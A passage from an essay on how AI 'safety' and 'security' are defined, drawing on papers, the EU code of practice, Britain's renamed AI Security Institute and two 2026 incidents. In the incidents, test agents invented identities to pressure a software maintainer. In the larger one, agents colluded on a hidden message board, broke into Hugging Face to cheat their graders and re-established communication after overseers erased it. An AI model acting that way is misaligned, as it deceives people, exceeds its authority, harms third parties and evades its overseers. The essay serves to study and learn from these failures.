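Their definitions are less consistent than their examples. In an opening passage, they use safety to mean undesirable behaviour, such as bias or invented facts, and security to cover adversarial threats and misuse. A few pages later, safety is the broader term and includes misuse, and later still they say they will use the two words interchangeably. They also released records of 10,796 runs of an NVIDIA research assistant, divided into a security half and a safety half. The safety half, too, consists mostly of attacks rather than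 accidents, but these attacks are meant to draw harmful content out of the assistant. Even with an inclusive definition, the team found it useful to divide the work, and divided it by the kind of harm rather than its cause.

Xiangyu Qi and colleagues had already asked developers to cover both properties in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024). According to Lin and colleagues, Qi's group found that the two research communities had developed separately, pursued different objectives and used the words inconsistently. For instance, only some researchers treated a model's resistance to attack as part of safety. Qi's group pointed out that the aviation and nuclear power industries often distinguish accidents from malicious acts and so ensure that somebody deals with each. Those industries are a mixed example, since this distinction did not stop the reinforced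 cockpit door from helping a hostile pilot. Qi's group also noted that an attacker can disable a safety measure such as a content filter, which is the reasoning behind security-informed safety.

### How the European code divides the duties

The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI has a chapter called "Safety and Security". The chapter applies to developers of the most capable models who choose to sign it. They start from a common set of large-scale risks, including help with chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the loss of human control over a model. They then make separate commitments on safety measures and security measures.

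The safety measures have to keep the risks from the model at an acceptable level, for example by filtering the training data or training the model to refuse certain requests. The security measures protect the model itself against theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release. The code therefore divides the measures mainly by what they protect, which is close to the definition based on the direction of harm. Both kinds of measures have to guard against malicious people. Safety measures have to withstand users who try to trick the model past its restrictions, a problem that Lin and colleagues assign to security.

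The security part of the code also treats the model as a possible insider, so developers have to guard against both employees who might steal a model and a model that might copy itself out of the company's computers. Under Lin and colleagues' definitions, a model that escaped because its goals were misaligned would be a safety problem. The code makes the people who guard against thieves responsible for containing it, and they would use many of the same barriers.

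A developer that signs the code writes one framework for safety and security and reports on both together. This is the version of the middle position in which separate teams start from a shared list of losses.

### Britain's renamed institute

The British government announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to evaluate the risks of the most advanced models. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute, keeping the initials AISI. Zhao uses the change to show that English speakers do not treat "safety" and "security" as interchangeable.

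Official statements disagreed somewhat about how much else had changed. In a written statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) said the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focused on", and Computer Weekly quoted him as saying the institute's work "won't change". But the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* also announced a new team to work with the Home Office on studying criminal misuse. Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’* reported that the institute would drop its focus on bias and free speech. A critic quoted in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* objected that excluding bias from the institute's work could leave a range of harms to people and society unaddressed.

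The change therefore had more to do with which losses the institute addressed than with what caused them. A recruitment program that unfairly rejects applicants and a misaligned agent both do harm without an attacker, but the institute kept studying misaligned agents.

"Security" also had a different meaning from the one Lin and colleagues give it. Kyle (2025) was concerned with the security of the country and its citizens, whereas they define the security of the AI system. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, he gave chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples of the risks. Criminals or hostile states could use a model that works normally for any of these, so a model could be perfectly secure in Lin and colleagues' sense and still help someone to make a weapon.

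The institute's later work is broader than its name suggests. Its page on the government website, *AI Security Institute*, gives its mission as helping governments to understand "the risks posed by advanced AI", without limiting these to attacks. The institute also houses the secretariat of the *International AI Safety Report*.

In July 2026 the institute had an incident of its own, which it described in its *Incident Report*. Its staff had run a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models, on simulated networks but with access to the real internet. In 10 of the runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

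Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. The institute's security team noticed unusual traffic, declared a "security incident" and contained it within about an hour of discovery. Although AISI has "security" in its name, it then began to analyse the events from the viewpoints of both cybersecurity and *alignment*, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and so to ask why the agent had behaved as it did.

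### The break-in at Hugging Face

A more serious incident had happened earlier that month, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. The test used large numbers of agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them had made contact on an improvised message board. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform where developers share AI models and data.

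According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data and passwords. They also took control of part of OpenAI's own research network. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data. The company describes what the agents did as dangerous actions "that no human directed".

Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion before it knew who was responsible, and reported it to law enforcement. Five days after Hugging Face made the attack public, OpenAI announced that its models had carried it out. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive as believing there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. The break-in would have been a serious crime if a person had committed it, but there was no human attacker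 to arrest.

### Whose intent counts

OpenAI's staff intended only a test. It is harder to say whether the agents intended the attack, because people disagree about whether a machine can intend anything. METR had the text in which a model works out its next step, a kind of evidence that investigators of human crimes lack. It studied about 1,300 records of this text and of the agents' actions.

Many agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it," and continued. A few refused to take part, and one vetoed another agent's plan to email a stranger because it judged the plan manipulative. But such objections rarely stopped the attack, and METR found no agent that tried to alert a human. These acts look intentional, if an intentional act is one done knowingly and for a purpose.

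Many of the agents had tasks that could not be solved in the intended way, and they were looking for a way to cheat the program that would mark their work. Harming Hugging Face was apparently not the purpose of the attack. METR examined 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and found that 97 were seeking information about this program. It used an AI model to sort the agents' motives and did not have time to check the results closely, so the figure is only a guide. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about the cheating. Most of the agents already had the right answers but believed that the program would also check how they had found them. It did not, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

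The agents resemble the worker who taped down the switch on his press, because they deliberately broke a rule to get through a task. The comparison is imperfect, since the worker injured himself and the agents harmed another company. If malice includes seeking a gain at someone else's expense, the agents are closer to the thief who copies the recipe.

The next table applies the main definitions to the break-in. The label can differ between the two companies because one ran the agents and the other was their target.

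| Definition | For OpenAI | For Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, by intent | Safety, because its models' behaviour was misaligned | Security if an agent can be an adversary, otherwise unclear |
| Malice as a purpose to harm | Safety | Safety |
| Malice as gain at another's expense | Security if an agent can seek a gain | Security on the same condition |
| Direction of harm | Safety, but neither for the damage to its own network | Security |
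| Ghosh and colleagues | Safety | Safety |
| Leveson | Safety | Safety |

The strangest result is in the second row, where the definition classifies an intrusion at Hugging Face as an accident, even though the intruders looked for weaknesses and used stolen passwords. Lin and colleagues avoid this result only by broadening the term "adversary", since every adversary they list is a person or a group of people.

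The break-in also weakens an argument for using malice to separate security from safety. Supporters of the exclusive position say that attackers need separate treatment because they adapt. Until now, nearly everything that adapted to get round a defence was a person with a hostile purpose. The agents adapted without a hostile purpose, which a safety engineer who studies only worn parts and honest mistakes would not expect from a fault. In early July, OpenAI's staff rebuilt the service the agents had been using to exchange messages, which erased the message board, and within days the agents had found another way to communicate.

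In other respects, the agents were more like employees than burglars, who would respond much less to being asked to stay within bounds. After the incident, OpenAI repeated the test with the standard instructions and surrounding software that it uses for its public products. These could reduce the models' tendency to break into other systems by a factor of more than 100.

### What the remedies had in common

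OpenAI grouped its remedies under security and monitoring, alignment, and incident response. The table below shows whether each main remedy would also have helped if an outside attacker had taken control of the agents.

| Remedy | Against misaligned agents | Against agents under an attacker's control |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate the test computers more strictly | Helps | Helps |
| Monitor the agents' reasoning and alert staff | Helps while the reasoning shows what they plan | Helps under the same condition |
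| Train models to stop when a task is impossible | Helps | Does little |
| Train models to distrust unauthorised instructions | Helps when agents mislead one another | Helps against prompt injection |
| Decide in advance who can halt a test | Helps | Helps |

Only the third remedy depends much on the cause. It removes the agents' reason to cheat, much as a guard that resets faster removes the worker's reason to tape down the switch. It would not stop an attacker with his own aims, because he would not care whether the task was possible.

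The fourth remedy deals with an event that is hard to classify under Lin and colleagues' definitions. An agent on the message board hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because it had no authority to do so. Another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent continued. This worked much like prompt injection, which Lin and colleagues call a security attack, but the instruction came from another misaligned agent, which makes it a safety failure. Developers can train models to reject such messages without deciding whether the event was a matter of safety or security.

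Hugging Face likewise had to fix the same weaknesses regardless of who had exploited them. These results are consistent with Leveson's claim that intent does not necessarily change the remedy. They do not show that one kind of specialist could have designed all the remedies, because isolating a network and training a model to give up gracefully require very different skills.

Before the break-in, however, the labels may have mattered more. OpenAI and AISI had both switched off filters that block dangerous requests about hacking. They had a good reason, since the filters would have hidden the abilities they wanted to measure. AISI describes these filters as a way to prevent misuse, and a trusted tester is not going to misuse the model. But METR thought the filters would probably also have blocked many of the agents' actions at Hugging Face. A control that developers see as protection against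 bad users can seem unnecessary when the users are their own staff, even though it also protects against the model.

OpenAI's first response shows a similar gap. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 5 July, after the agents' activity caused an outage, the company opened a security incident. The security staff closed the weakness they had found, removed exposed passwords and rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed. The leaders of that response did not know how much the agents had been communicating, and they had not learned why the agents kept trying to gain unauthorized access. The attack on Hugging Face began within a week.

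Better communication could have prevented this without changing any definitions, so the episode supports the middle position at least as well as the inclusive one. OpenAI drew much the same lesson in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which says that the behaviour of agents does "not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories". The company is adding rules for misaligned behaviour to its plan for AI safety incidents, including which safety and security staff must take part and who may stop a test. If the staff on call cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity before anyone has decided what kind of incident it is.
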